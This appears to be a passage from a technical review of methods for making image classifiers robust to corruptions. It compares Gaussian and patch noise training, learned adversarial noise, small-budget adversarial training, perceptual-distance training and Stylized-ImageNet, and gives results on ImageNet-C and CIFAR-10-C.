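Salt-and-pepper noise replaced up to 95% of the pixels during training. For uniform noise, the program converted each photograph to grayscale and cut its contrast to 30% before adding the noise. Rusak and colleagues say these noise levels were far higher than those in their own work.

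Ford and colleagues trained an Inception v3, another convolutional network, on the full ImageNet. For each image they drew $\sigma$ uniformly between 0 and 0.4. Accuracy on the stored ImageNet-C files rose from 38.8% to 42.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.2%. The gain was larger, from 45.0% to 52.6%, when they applied the corruptions in memory, but that average excludes motion blur, snow and frost for technical reasons.

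Most of the difference comes from the noise corruptions. On the strongest Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network had 57% accuracy when the noise was applied in memory and 10% on the stored JPEG files. JPEG compression changes the noise in ways people hardly see, but this was enough to remove the benefit of the training. This is an example of the narrow learning that Geirhos and colleagues had described.

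### Fine-tuning with half-clean batches

Rusak and colleagues obtained much larger gains on the stored files. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it for 30 to 90 epochs (passes through the training set) at a low learning rate, with Gaussian noise on half of each batch. They tuned $\sigma$, trying both single values and sets from which the program drew one value per image. Training from random weights for 120 epochs gave worse results.

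The best single value was about 0.5. It raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 49.4%, and on the 12 corruptions that are not noise from 42.3% to 47.1%. Clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.9%. The network also tolerated about twice as much Gaussian noise before it mislabeled an image.

Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, so Rusak and colleagues also trained a network with speckle noise, which is proportional to a pixel's brightness and is one of the benchmark's extra corruptions for tuning. That network reached 46.4%. The table compares these results with AugMix. Its group means are calculated from accuracies that Rusak and colleagues rounded to whole points.

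| ResNet-50 training | All 15 (%) | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.2 | 26.7 | 35.1 | 46.1 | 45.6 |
| Speckle noise | 46.4 | 54.0 | 37.8 | 47.3 | 48.8 |
| Gaussian, $\sigma$ from a set up to 0.38 | 49.2 | 65.3 | 38.5 | 47.3 | 49.8 |
| Gaussian, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 49.4 | 58.0 | 42.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 |
| AugMix | 48.3 | 40.0 | 46.5 | 50.0 | 55.0 |

About three-quarters of the total gain from training with speckle noise comes from the three noise corruptions, even though the test set does not include speckle noise itself. AugMix scores lower overall than Gaussian training at $\sigma = 0.5$ but higher in every group except noise. Its clean accuracy is also higher, at 77.5%.

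Rusak and colleagues repeated the experiment with Inception v3 to compare their results directly with those of Ford and colleagues. The averages below are calculated from the accuracies they list for the stored files.

| Inception v3 training | Clean (%) | 3 noise types | 12 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues, standard | 75.9 | 35.2 | 39.4 |
| Ford and colleagues, $\sigma$ up to 0.4 | 74.2 | 38.9 | 43.4 |
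| Rusak and colleagues, standard | 77.2 | 40.3 | 42.0 |
| Rusak and colleagues, $\sigma = 0.4$ | 78.1 | 59.9 | 46.9 |
| Rusak and colleagues, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 77.9 | 61.1 | 47.4 |

Rusak and colleagues describe the earlier effect on other corruption types as very weak, but the two groups' gains on the 12 other corruptions are similar at a strength of 0.4, at 4.0 and 4.9 points. The gains differ much more on the noise corruptions, where the earlier network gained 3.7 points and the newer one almost 20. So the main benefit of the newer procedure was a network that still recognizes noisy images after JPEG compression. The procedures differed in several ways (fine-tuning, clean images, a fixed $\sigma$), and these results don't show which of them mattered. The extra epochs may also have contributed to the rise in clean accuracy.

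### Choosing the noise level

The set of $\sigma$ values in the first table was 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38, which are the five severities of Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. Training on this set gave the best accuracy on noise, as expected, but 45.2% on the other corruptions, compared with 47.1% for the single value of 0.5. Rusak and colleagues conclude that drawing $\sigma$ from a range is unnecessary, and harmful on corruptions other than noise.

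The paper doesn't offer a mechanism, but noise strength is a likely one. The fixed value is higher than any in the set. In the small-noise expansion, the penalty grows with $\sigma^2$, which averages 0.053 over the set and is 0.25 for the fixed value, almost five times as much. Clipping and the size of the noise make that ratio inexact. The results on individual corruptions fit this explanation. The fixed value gained most on defocus blur, glass blur, zoom blur and pixelation, where it was four or five points better. All four remove fine detail. A network trained with only mild noise can keep using some of that detail, while strong noise hides it. On fog and contrast, where loss of fine detail is not the main problem, the fixed value was one or two points worse.

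If this is right, the advantage comes mostly from using strong noise rather than from using only one level. The "single" level is actually a mixture, since half of the images have no noise. A fairer test of a range against a single value would include levels both above and below 0.5.

The best noise level also depends on the images. Ford and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with $\sigma$ drawn from 0 up to a limit. A limit of 0.1 raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 76.3% with ordinary training to 81.2%, but a limit of 0.4 lowered it to 74.7%. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so a network has fewer pixels over which to average out the noise. Small size can't be the only factor, though, because Rusak and colleagues again found an optimum near 0.5 on MNIST-C, a corrupted set of 28-pixel handwritten digits. Digits are simple, high-contrast shapes that survive heavy noise.

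Training with strong noise lowers accuracy on clean images if the training data includes no clean images. In Ford and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, clean accuracy fell from 75.9% without noise to 75.2%, 74.2% and 72.4% at noise levels of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8.

### Noise inside a patch

Another way to keep some undisturbed detail in the training data is to add noise to only part of each image. Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, do this as follows:

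1. Choose a random point in the image and center a square of width $W$ on it. Parts of the square may fall outside the image.
2. Draw $\sigma$ uniformly between 0 and a maximum.
3. Add Gaussian noise of that strength inside the square, and clip the result to the valid range.

Patch noise with a very large square is ordinary Gaussian noise. With a small square and very strong noise, it approaches Cutout, because almost nothing of the original patch remains visible. In experiments by Lopes and colleagues, Cutout tended to raise clean accuracy without improving robustness to noise, while Gaussian noise did the reverse. They wanted patch noise to combine the advantages of both.

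On CIFAR-10, Patch Gaussian raised a Wide ResNet's clean accuracy from 96.2% to 96.6% and lowered its mCE from 100 to 79.7, whereas Gaussian noise over the whole image gave 94.1% and 88.7. With noise corruptions left out of the evaluation, Patch Gaussian still had an mCE of 85.8, while whole-image Gaussian noise had 99.5, practically no improvement.

The gains on ImageNet were smaller. ResNet-50's mCE on the stored files fell from 75.3 to 71.4, or from 76.3 to 73.6 with the noise corruptions excluded, and its clean accuracy fell from 76.4% to 76.0%. The much deeper ResNet-200 kept its clean accuracy (78.7% against 78.6%), and its mCE fell from 67.5 to 60.4. Lopes and colleagues conclude that clean accuracy rises only for networks that are large relative to their dataset. Unlike ordinary noise training, the method slightly reduced ResNet-50's errors on fog and contrast.

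However, the comparison with ordinary Gaussian noise was uneven. For each augmentation, Lopes and colleagues chose the settings that gave the most robustness to noise while keeping clean accuracy above a threshold (76.0% for ResNet-50). Their chosen Gaussian network reached only 75.6% and used noise of at most $\sigma = 0.1$, while the Patch Gaussian network used noise up to $\sigma = 1.0$. Rusak and colleagues' network with $\sigma = 0.5$ later reached 47.1% on the corruptions other than noise, compared with 43.7% for Patch Gaussian, at nearly the same clean accuracy. Leaving half of the images untouched may therefore work better than leaving part of each image untouched, although fine-tuning could also explain the difference.

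Fourier heat maps suggest how Patch Gaussian preserves clean accuracy. Lopes and colleagues drew maps for both the first layer's output and the final error. The first layer suppressed high frequencies in networks trained with Gaussian noise but let them through in Patch Gaussian networks. The final predictions of Patch Gaussian networks were still less sensitive to high-frequency waves than those of a standard network. On high-pass-filtered photographs, Patch Gaussian networks were about as accurate as standard ones, and Gaussian-trained ones did much worse. To make the differences visible, Lopes and colleagues used much stronger Gaussian noise and larger Cutout patches here than in their accuracy tables. They report the same pattern of reduced high-frequency sensitivity at all strengths.

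Patch Gaussian can also be combined with other methods. Adding it to AutoAugment improved a ResNet-50's mCE from 67.4 to 65.6 and its clean accuracy from 77.0% to 77.3%. In object detection, Patch Gaussian raised the mean average precision on clean photographs from 33.2% to 34.2%, while ordinary Gaussian noise lowered it to 29.3%. On noisy photographs, both raised it from 11.6% to 26.1%.

### Other noise distributions

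The small-noise expansion uses only the mean and variance of the noise and the independence of its values, so it predicts that uniform noise has the same effect as Gaussian noise of equal variance. Rusak and colleagues' measurements agree well with this. The median noise norm at which a standard ResNet-50 mislabeled an image was 39.0 for Gaussian noise and 39.1 for uniform noise. Training with Gaussian noise at $\sigma = 0.5$ raised these thresholds to 74.8 and 74.9. Accuracy on impulse noise, the benchmark's colored version of salt-and-pepper noise, rose from 24% to 57%. Robustness to one type of noise can therefore transfer to another at moderate strengths, contrary to what the 2018 experiments suggested.

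Heavy-tailed noise is a harder case, since most pixels barely change and a few change enormously. Yuan and colleagues generate it from the symmetric alpha-stable family, whose members have the characteristic function (the Fourier transform of the probability density)

$$\phi(t) = \exp(-\gamma\,|t|^{\alpha}), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 2 .$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the spread of the noise, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of its tails. At $\alpha = 2$ the noise is Gaussian, at $\alpha = 1$ it is Cauchy, and for every $\alpha$ below 2 its variance is infinite. They made ten noisy copies of each training set, kept the clean originals, and searched for a good $\gamma$ for each $\alpha$.

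Training with $\alpha$ near 1 worked well on test noise with tails of many different weights, and on clean or Gaussian test data it was at least as good as Gaussian training. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend it when nothing is known about the test noise. The advantage was smaller for images than for time series such as heartbeat recordings, perhaps because clipping cuts off the tails. Much of the comparison also uses test noise from the same family as the training noise, which favors alpha-stable training. Yuan and colleagues also report an advantage on MNIST-C and CIFAR-10-C, but the networks were small. They used a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a fully connected network with three units per layer for MNIST.

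Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, vary the norm used to measure the noise. The $p$-norm of a change $\delta$ is $\big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\big)^{1/p}$. A limit on the 1-norm restricts the total change but allows a few large ones, while a limit on the $\infty$-norm restricts how much any single value can change. They found that training with a combination of noises limited in different norms significantly improved corruption robustness. This doesn't contradict Rusak and colleagues' result on ranges of $\sigma$, which concerned different strengths of one kind of noise.

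### Corruptions that remain difficult

Rusak and colleagues' best Gaussian network did not improve on brightness or contrast and lost two points on fog, in line with the low-frequency losses described earlier. On snow it gained only two points, to 35% accuracy. Snowflakes cover groups of neighboring pixels, a pattern that noise drawn independently for each pixel almost never produces. Noise generators that learn such local patterns do somewhat better. Accuracy rose from 39% to 43% on motion blur and from 36% to 42% on zoom blur, but AugMix reached 54% and 49%. Accuracy on glass blur rose 11 points but reached only 38%.

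All the ImageNet results above are for convolutional networks from 2018 to 2020. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another, may respond differently to the same noise.

Networks can still make errors on the noise they were trained with. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of $\sigma = 0.15$ until it labeled 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly. Its accuracy on new images with the same noise was 77.5%.

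## Training with learned worst-case noise

Some noise distributions may cause a classifier to make more errors than Gaussian noise of the same overall strength. Rusak and colleagues trained a small neural network, the noise generator, to find such distributions, and trained the classifier on the noise it produced. They call this Adversarial Noise Training (ANT).

### The generator and the objective

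The generator $g_\phi$ turns a grid of Gaussian random numbers $z$ into noise for a whole image. It has four convolutional layers and only 983 adjustable weights. Each convolution uses a 1x1 kernel, so the noise at one pixel is independent of the noise at its neighbors, although the three color values within a pixel can be related. The initial weights make the output Gaussian, and training changes its distribution.

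Without a limit, the generator could raise the classifier's loss simply by making the noise stronger. The program therefore rescales the noise until the change to the image, after clipping, has a fixed norm $R$. Rusak and colleagues set $R = 135$, the average norm of clipped Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.5$. The full objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I)}\big[\, L\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{clip}_R(x+g_\phi(z))),\, y\big) \,\big],$$

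where $\mathrm{clip}_R$ stands for the rescaling and clipping. Updates to the classifier's weights $\theta$ lower the loss, updates to the generator's weights $\phi$ raise it, and the two alternate.

In ordinary adversarial training, the maximum is inside the average over images:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y) \Big].$$

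This search finds a separate perturbation $\delta$ for every image and can arrange it precisely across many pixels. ANT's generator never receives the image, so it has to find one noise distribution that reduces accuracy on average. That makes the attack much weaker, which is why the noise can be much larger.

Two additions keep the training from stalling:

- **Experience replay.** The program saves the generator at regular intervals. Half of each batch is clean, 30% has noise from the current generator, and 20% has noise from saved ones, so that the classifier doesn't forget how to handle earlier noise.
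- **Restarts.** A generator can get stuck on one kind of noise. Every third of an epoch, the program pauses, trains a new generator from scratch against the current classifier, and swaps it in. Over 80 epochs this makes about 240 generators. Rusak and colleagues call the restarts crucial but give no score without them.

In a second version, one of the generator's layers has 3x3 kernels, so the noise can form small clumps, somewhat like snow or rain. Because this gives the generator more ways to fool the classifier, Rusak and colleagues lowered $R$ to 70 to keep the training about as difficult as before. The two versions are called ANT 1x1 and ANT 3x3.

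### Tolerance to noise

To measure tolerance, Rusak and colleagues added noise in a random direction to each test image and increased it until the network made an error. The table gives the median norm of the noise at that point. For the last column, they trained four new generators against each finished network.

| ResNet-50 training | Gaussian noise | Gaussian noise, per pixel value | Learned noise |
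|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.0 | 0.10 | 15.7 |
| Gaussian, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 74.8 | 0.19 | 31.8 |
| ANT 1x1 | 136.7 | 0.35 | 95.4 |

The per-pixel figures are the norm divided by $\sqrt{224 \times 224 \times 3} \approx 388$, ignoring clipping. With clipping, a norm of 136.7 corresponds to Gaussian noise with $\sigma$ slightly above 0.5. Learned noise fooled the standard network at less than half the norm of Gaussian noise. After ANT, learned noise was still more damaging than Gaussian noise, but by a smaller factor.

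The middle row is odd because that network trained on noise with a norm of about 135, yet it failed on half of the test images at a norm of 74.8 or less. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, describe an effect they call σ-overfitting that could explain this. When they added noise of $\sigma = 0.05$ to every training image of a CIFAR-10 network, its loss was lowest at about that noise strength and higher on cleaner images. Leaving half of the training images clean raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%, which also helps explain why Rusak and colleagues' half-clean batches worked well.

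On ImageNet-100, a subset with every tenth ImageNet class, half-clean batches did not completely remove the effect. The loss still peaked near $\sigma = 0.2$, where it was about 1.6 times as high as at 0.45. A search that starts from the clean image and stops at the first error would tend to stop at such a peak, and 74.8 corresponds to a per-pixel deviation of 0.19, which is close to it. If the full ImageNet network had the same weakness, part of ANT's apparent doubling of noise tolerance came from removing that weakness.

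### Results on ImageNet-C

The table gives accuracy in percent. The noise column is calculated from accuracies that Rusak and colleagues rounded to whole points. Brackets again mark overlap between training and test noise.

| ResNet-50 training | Clean | All 15 | 3 noise types | 12 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 75.9 | (49.4) | 58.0 | 47.1 |
| ANT 1x1 | 76.0 | (51.1) | 65.0 | 47.7 |
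| ANT 1x1 without replay | 75.7 | (48.9) | 58.3 | 46.5 |
| ANT 3x3 | 76.1 | 50.4 | 64.3 | 47.0 |
| ANT 1x1 and stylized images | 74.9 | (52.2) | 64.0 | 49.2 |
| ANT 3x3 and stylized images | 74.1 | 52.6 | 61.0 | 50.6 |

Rusak and colleagues do not bracket the ANT 3x3 results because they consider its clumped noise different enough from the benchmark's. That judgment is doubtful, since ANT 3x3 gains almost as much on the three noise types as ANT 1x1 does. Kireev and colleagues point out that a shortcut in the generator passes some of its Gaussian input straight to the output, and mark the method as overlapping with the test corruptions.

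The other 12 corruptions are a safer comparison, and the learned noise has little advantage on them. ANT 1x1 is 0.6 points better than plain Gaussian noise, and ANT 3x3 is 0.1 points worse. AugMix, at 50.4%, is well ahead of both.

The same is true of the best overall result, 52.6%, which combines ANT 3x3 with stylized images (photographs repainted in the style of paintings). Rusak and colleagues also combined stylized images with ordinary Gaussian noise. That network's average accuracy on the 12 corruptions, calculated from their rounded figures, is 50.5%, the same as for the ANT 3x3 combination. Compared with Gaussian noise, the learned noise helped only on the noise corruptions, where it raised accuracy from about 56% to 61%.

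Clumped noise helped with snow, as intended. ANT 3x3 reached 39% accuracy on it, compared with 36% for ANT 1x1 and 35% for Gaussian training. But ANT 3x3 was worse than ANT 1x1 on all four types of blur. Its noise has about half the norm, so it probably hides less of the fine detail that blur removes.

Without replay, ANT 1x1 lost 2.2 points overall and fell below Gaussian training. It also seems to matter that the generator can produce non-Gaussian noise. With a single-layer generator of 12 weights, ANT 1x1 reached 49.5%, nearly the same as Gaussian training. A single layer without a nonlinearity can only rescale, shift and mix a pixel's three random numbers, so its output is still Gaussian before the rescaling to norm $R$. A two-layer generator with 143 weights reached 50.8%, and larger ones added little.

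The method also raised the accuracy of DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, from 44.0% to 46.8% on the 12 corruptions. On MNIST-C, ANT and Gaussian training both reached 92.4%.

Kireev and colleagues ran their own test of ANT 3x3 on a ResNet-18 with ImageNet-100. Accuracy on corrupted images rose from 47.5% to 57.7%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 86.6% to 85.9%. Training with Gaussian noise on half the images reached 55.2% on corrupted images and 83.8% on clean ones, but it started from random weights, while ANT fine-tuned a trained network. AugMix with its consistency loss was better than both, at 59.3% on corrupted images and 88.4% on clean ones.

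### Ordinary adversarial training and its budget

Rusak and colleagues designed ANT partly because ordinary adversarial training had performed poorly on ImageNet-C. It lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-50 mentioned earlier by ten points, to 29.1%, and that of a ResNet-152 from 45.0% to 35.0%. The ResNet-50's accuracy on contrast corruptions fell from 39.1% to 7.8%. Ford and colleagues had predicted a year earlier that robustness to attacks and to corruptions should improve together.

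Kireev and colleagues argue that the earlier tests used the wrong budget, the limit $\varepsilon$ on the perturbation. For those tests, researchers took published networks trained to resist strong attacks and tested them on corruptions without adjusting the budget. Kireev and colleagues instead trained CIFAR-10 networks at a range of budgets. The table shows how accurate these networks were on CIFAR-10-C, in percent, when training limited the perturbation's 2-norm, its ordinary length.

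| Budget $\varepsilon$ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 79.4 | 73.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 71.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 63.5 | 59.3 | 50.5 | 44.0 |

The best budget, 0.1, typically changes each pixel value by 0.0018, less than half of one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. Accuracy was four points lower at the commonly used budget of 0.5. With a limit on the ∞-norm, accuracy was 82.7% at 1/255 and 73.8% at the standard 8/255. At the smaller budgets, one gradient step per image was enough for the search, which doubles the computation. Kireev and colleagues used ten steps at 8/255 and above.

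Three differences help to reconcile this with Rusak and colleagues' results:

- **Budget.** A large budget costs clean accuracy, and corruption accuracy falls with it. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 in Rusak and colleagues' attack tests had a clean accuracy of 60.5%, about 15 points below the standard network.
- **Norm.** The networks that did badly on ImageNet-C had trained against ∞-norm attacks. At the best budgets, the 2-norm was better by 0.7 points on both of Kireev and colleagues' datasets, so the choice of norm explains only a little.
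- **Dataset.** On ImageNet-100, even the best budgets raised corruption accuracy only from 47.5% to 47.7% (∞-norm) and 48.4% (2-norm).

A small perturbation budget therefore avoids most of the damage that Rusak and colleagues saw, but the large gain on CIFAR-10 mostly disappears on larger photographs. Kireev and colleagues did not test the full ImageNet because searching over budgets would have required too much computation.

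It is surprising that such tiny perturbations help, since the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C mostly have norms between 1 and 13. Kireev and colleagues cite Ford and colleagues' geometric argument that moving the nearest error farther from an image also moves the typical error farther away. They add that Gaussian training averages the loss over noise of approximately one norm and doesn't guarantee robustness to smaller perturbations, while adversarial training covers the whole ball around the image. Penalizing the gradient directly should be nearly equivalent to adversarial training for very small perturbations, but it reached only about 78%.

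They conclude that adversarial training beats Gaussian noise, but this holds only when every training image is noisy. When half the images were clean, Gaussian training scored higher than adversarial training (85.0% against 83.4%), though it had the advantage of training on one of the test corruptions. On the 12 corruptions other than noise, the two methods score almost the same (83.8% and 83.9%, calculated from their figures), compared with 80.1% for standard training.

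The losses on fog and contrast appear even at the smallest budget, but the loss on fog is avoidable. AdvProp, a 2020 method that Kireev and colleagues also tested, trains on both clean and adversarial images and normalizes the two groups separately inside the network. It kept 88.2% accuracy on fog. It was weaker on noise, but it averaged 84.8% over the 12 other corruptions, the highest of these methods.

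### Limiting the perceived change

The 2-norm is a poor measure of how different two images look. In CIFAR-10-C, for example, brightness and fog changes have similar norms, but fog causes many more errors. LPIPS, a learned perceptual distance, compares the activations (internal outputs) that the two images produce in a neural network:

$$d(x,x')^2 = \sum_{l} \alpha_l \,\lVert \phi_l(x) - \phi_l(x') \rVert_2^2,$$

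where $\phi_l$ is the output of layer $l$ and $\alpha_l$ its weight. Finding the worst image within a given LPIPS distance is slow, because the distance itself depends on a network.

Kireev and colleagues simplify the problem by perturbing the activations directly. Write the classifier as a chain of layers $g_1, \dots, g_K$. Their method, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training or RLAT, solves

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_K} L\big(g_K(\dots g_2(g_1(x+\delta_1)+\delta_2)\dots+\delta_K),\, y\big), \qquad \lVert\delta_l\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon_l .$$

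The relaxation drops the requirement that an actual image produce these activations. One gradient step is then enough. Only some layers are perturbed, each with its own limit $\varepsilon_l$.

On CIFAR-10-C, RLAT reached 84.1% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for the 2-norm, but its clean accuracy was 93.1% instead of 93.6%. Results varied by about 0.2 points across three runs. On ImageNet-100, RLAT improved accuracy from 48.4% to 48.8%. Training on CIFAR-10 took 1.8 hours with RLAT, compared with 0.8 hours for standard training and 9.4 hours for Fast PAT, an earlier perceptual method that reached 80.6%.

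RLAT is more useful as an addition to other methods. Adding it to AugMix with the consistency loss raised accuracy from 88.6% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10-C and from 59.3% to 61.1% on corrupted ImageNet-100 images, although accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 images fell from 88.4% to 87.1%. On CIFAR-10-C, it also improved ANT 3x3 by 0.6 points and DeepAugment, which distorts images by passing them through perturbed networks, by 2.5 points.

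Kireev and colleagues chose all budgets using the test corruptions. When they chose again using the benchmark's four tuning corruptions, they got the same budgets in all but one case, where the test accuracy did not change.

### Later learned noise

Newer generators can take the image into account. The one in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) receives the clean image along with Gaussian samples. A consistency loss then compares the classifier's predictions for the clean, attacked and noisy versions. The method is designed to resist several types of attack at once, not corruptions.

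*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) instead fits a generator, a conditional variational autoencoder, to examples of the CIFAR-10 corruptions. Training with its output gave 3 to 5% better accuracy than training directly on the corruptions. Because the generator learns from the benchmark's own corruptions, this result is little evidence of how well the method handles unseen ones. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) compares ways of using such a generator. The method that needs the least computation picks a random setting for each batch. Another needs more because it searches for the worst setting by gradient steps, and hybrids start that search from a random setting.

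Other work trains the generator to produce helpful rather than harmful noise. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Augmentation of Contrastive Learning is Estimating Positive-incentive Noise*, use this noise to create different views of an image for contrastive learning, which trains a model without labels by comparing such views. *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) applies the idea to detectors of synthetic images and reports a 12% gain in accuracy for one pretrained model.

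*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) adds noise inside the network, as RLAT does, but draws it at random with correlations between units. On CIFAR-10, this noise protected against medium and strong attacks better than Gaussian noise on the input did, and combining the two worked better still. These results are for attacks, so they don't show whether correlated internal noise helps with fog or blur.

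Adversarial training itself has changed little as a defense against corruptions. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) compares several adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10-C. The paper's method beats the runner-up, plain adversarial training, by 0.57% on average.

Noise without a learned generator remains competitive. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) uses only impulse and Gaussian noise and reports substantial gains for ResNets and vision transformers, with almost no extra computation. ImageNet-C contains both types of noise, so its average score probably overstates the method's robustness. The paper also reports gains on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, which doesn't have this overlap.

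## Training on stylized images

Style transfer replaces a photograph's textures, whereas noise only covers them with grain. A program repaints the photograph with the colors, contrast and brushwork of another picture but mostly preserves the outlines of the objects. If every training image gets a randomly chosen style, texture no longer predicts the class, so the network has to rely on something else. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) trained networks this way and attributed the resulting robustness to a greater reliance on shape. Later experiments confirm the robustness but mostly contradict that explanation.

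### Making Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues used adaptive instance normalization (AdaIN), a fast style-transfer method that Huang and Belongie introduced in 2017. It works as follows:

1. An encoder, the pretrained network VGG-19, turns the photograph and a painting into feature channels. Each channel records how strongly one visual pattern is present at each position.
2. In every channel, the program replaces the photograph's mean and standard deviation with the painting's.
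3. A decoder, a second network trained to reconstruct images from such features, turns the result back into a picture.

Let $a$ be one channel of the photograph's features and $b$ the same channel for the painting. The second step is then

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(a,b) = \sigma(b)\,\frac{a-\mu(a)}{\sigma(a)} + \mu(b),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all positions in the channel. Suppose a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in the photograph, and mean 5 and standard deviation 3 in the painting. A position with the value 4 lies two standard deviations above the photograph's mean. Its new value is $5 + 3 \times 2 = 11$, which is two standard deviations above the painting's mean. Each pattern is still strongest in the same places, so the object keeps its layout. How strong and how variable the pattern is overall now depends on the painting.

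A further parameter $\alpha$ controls the strength of the effect. With encoder $E$, decoder $D$, photograph $x$ and painting $s$, the output is

$$D\big((1-\alpha)\,E(x) + \alpha\,\mathrm{AdaIN}(E(x),E(s))\big).$$

Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet by setting $\alpha = 1$ and stylizing every ImageNet photograph once, each with a random painting from a collection of 79,434, while keeping the original labels.

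To check that local texture was no longer useful for classifying stylized images, they trained BagNets, variants of ResNet-50 that can only use small windows of the image. With 9 by 9 pixel windows, the correct class was among a BagNet's five best guesses for 70.0% of ordinary images but only 10.0% of stylized ones. The full ResNet-50 reached 92.9% and 79.0%. Small patches are therefore nearly enough to classify ordinary ImageNet photographs, but not stylized ones.

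### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues also built a test of whether a network relies on shape or texture. They took 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, from 16 everyday classes, and 48 images of textures from the same classes, such as elephant skin or a large group of bottles. All four networks in their study classified these originals correctly. They then used style transfer to make images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They chose an older, slower method than AdaIN so that the results would not depend on one stylization technique.

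The shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}} .$$

Ten people viewed each image for 300 milliseconds, with instructions that favored neither shape nor texture. Their shape bias was 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for a standard ResNet-50. The other networks ranged from 17.2% (VGG-16) to 42.9% (AlexNet). A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%.

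Shape bias is a ratio that leaves out every image for which a network chooses neither the shape class nor the texture class. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019), a ResNet-50 with a shape bias of 19.5% chose the shape class for 11.7% of the images and the texture class for 48.4%, so about 40% of its answers matched neither. A high shape bias therefore doesn't mean that a network is good at recognizing shapes.

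### Clean and corruption accuracy

Geirhos and colleagues compared three ways of using the stylized images with ordinary training. The table gives the results for ResNet-50.

| Training images | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 39.2 | 76.7 |
| Stylized | 60.2 | 39.4 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6 | 45.2 | 69.3 |
| Both, then fine-tuning on ordinary | 76.7 | 41.5 | 73.8 |

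Rusak and colleagues measured the ImageNet-C accuracies of 39.2% and 45.2%. The other two are calculated from the corruption errors in Geirhos and colleagues' paper, using AlexNet errors inferred from the standard network's figures. The same calculation gives 45.2% for training on both sets, which matches the measured value.

Training on stylized images alone gives practically the same accuracy on corrupted images as ordinary training. Accuracy falls by 21 points under corruption instead of 37, because the network's clean accuracy is 16 points lower. Training on both stylized and ordinary images keeps most of the clean accuracy and raises corruption accuracy by six points. Final fine-tuning on ordinary images raises clean accuracy slightly above the standard network's but removes more than half of the robustness gain.

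The fine-tuned network was the best of the four for object detection. When Geirhos and colleagues built a detector on each network, mean average precision on the Pascal VOC photographs was 70.7% for the standard network, 74.0% for the one trained on both sets and 75.1% for the fine-tuned one.

Based on Rusak and colleagues' averages, training on both sets raised accuracy by 13 points on the three noise corruptions and by 4.3 points on the other 12, to 46.6%. Accuracy fell only on zoom blur and brightness, and only slightly. Training with plain Gaussian noise on half of each batch gives slightly higher accuracy on the same 12 corruptions, at 47.1%, and lowers clean accuracy less. Stylization is more useful when combined with noise, as the results for learned noise in the previous section showed.

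### Sensitivity to high and low frequencies

The evidence on how networks trained on stylized images respond to different frequencies comes from filtered and corrupted images, because neither Geirhos and colleagues nor the later critics discussed below drew Fourier heat maps for these networks. Geirhos and colleagues tested the network trained only on stylized images on noise, reduced contrast, high-pass and low-pass filtering, and several other distortions. It was more robust than the standard network to almost all of them, but less robust to low-pass filtering, which blurs images. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain too much high-frequency detail and that the network relies on sharp edges.

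The ImageNet-C results show the same contrast. Under Gaussian noise, the stylized network keeps 61% of its clean accuracy, calculated as above, while the standard network keeps 38%. Under defocus blur, the stylized network keeps 45% and the standard network 51%. The stylized network is thus less affected by added high-frequency noise but depends more on high-frequency detail already in the image. A heat map might show only the first effect, since it measures the response to adding waves, not to removing them.

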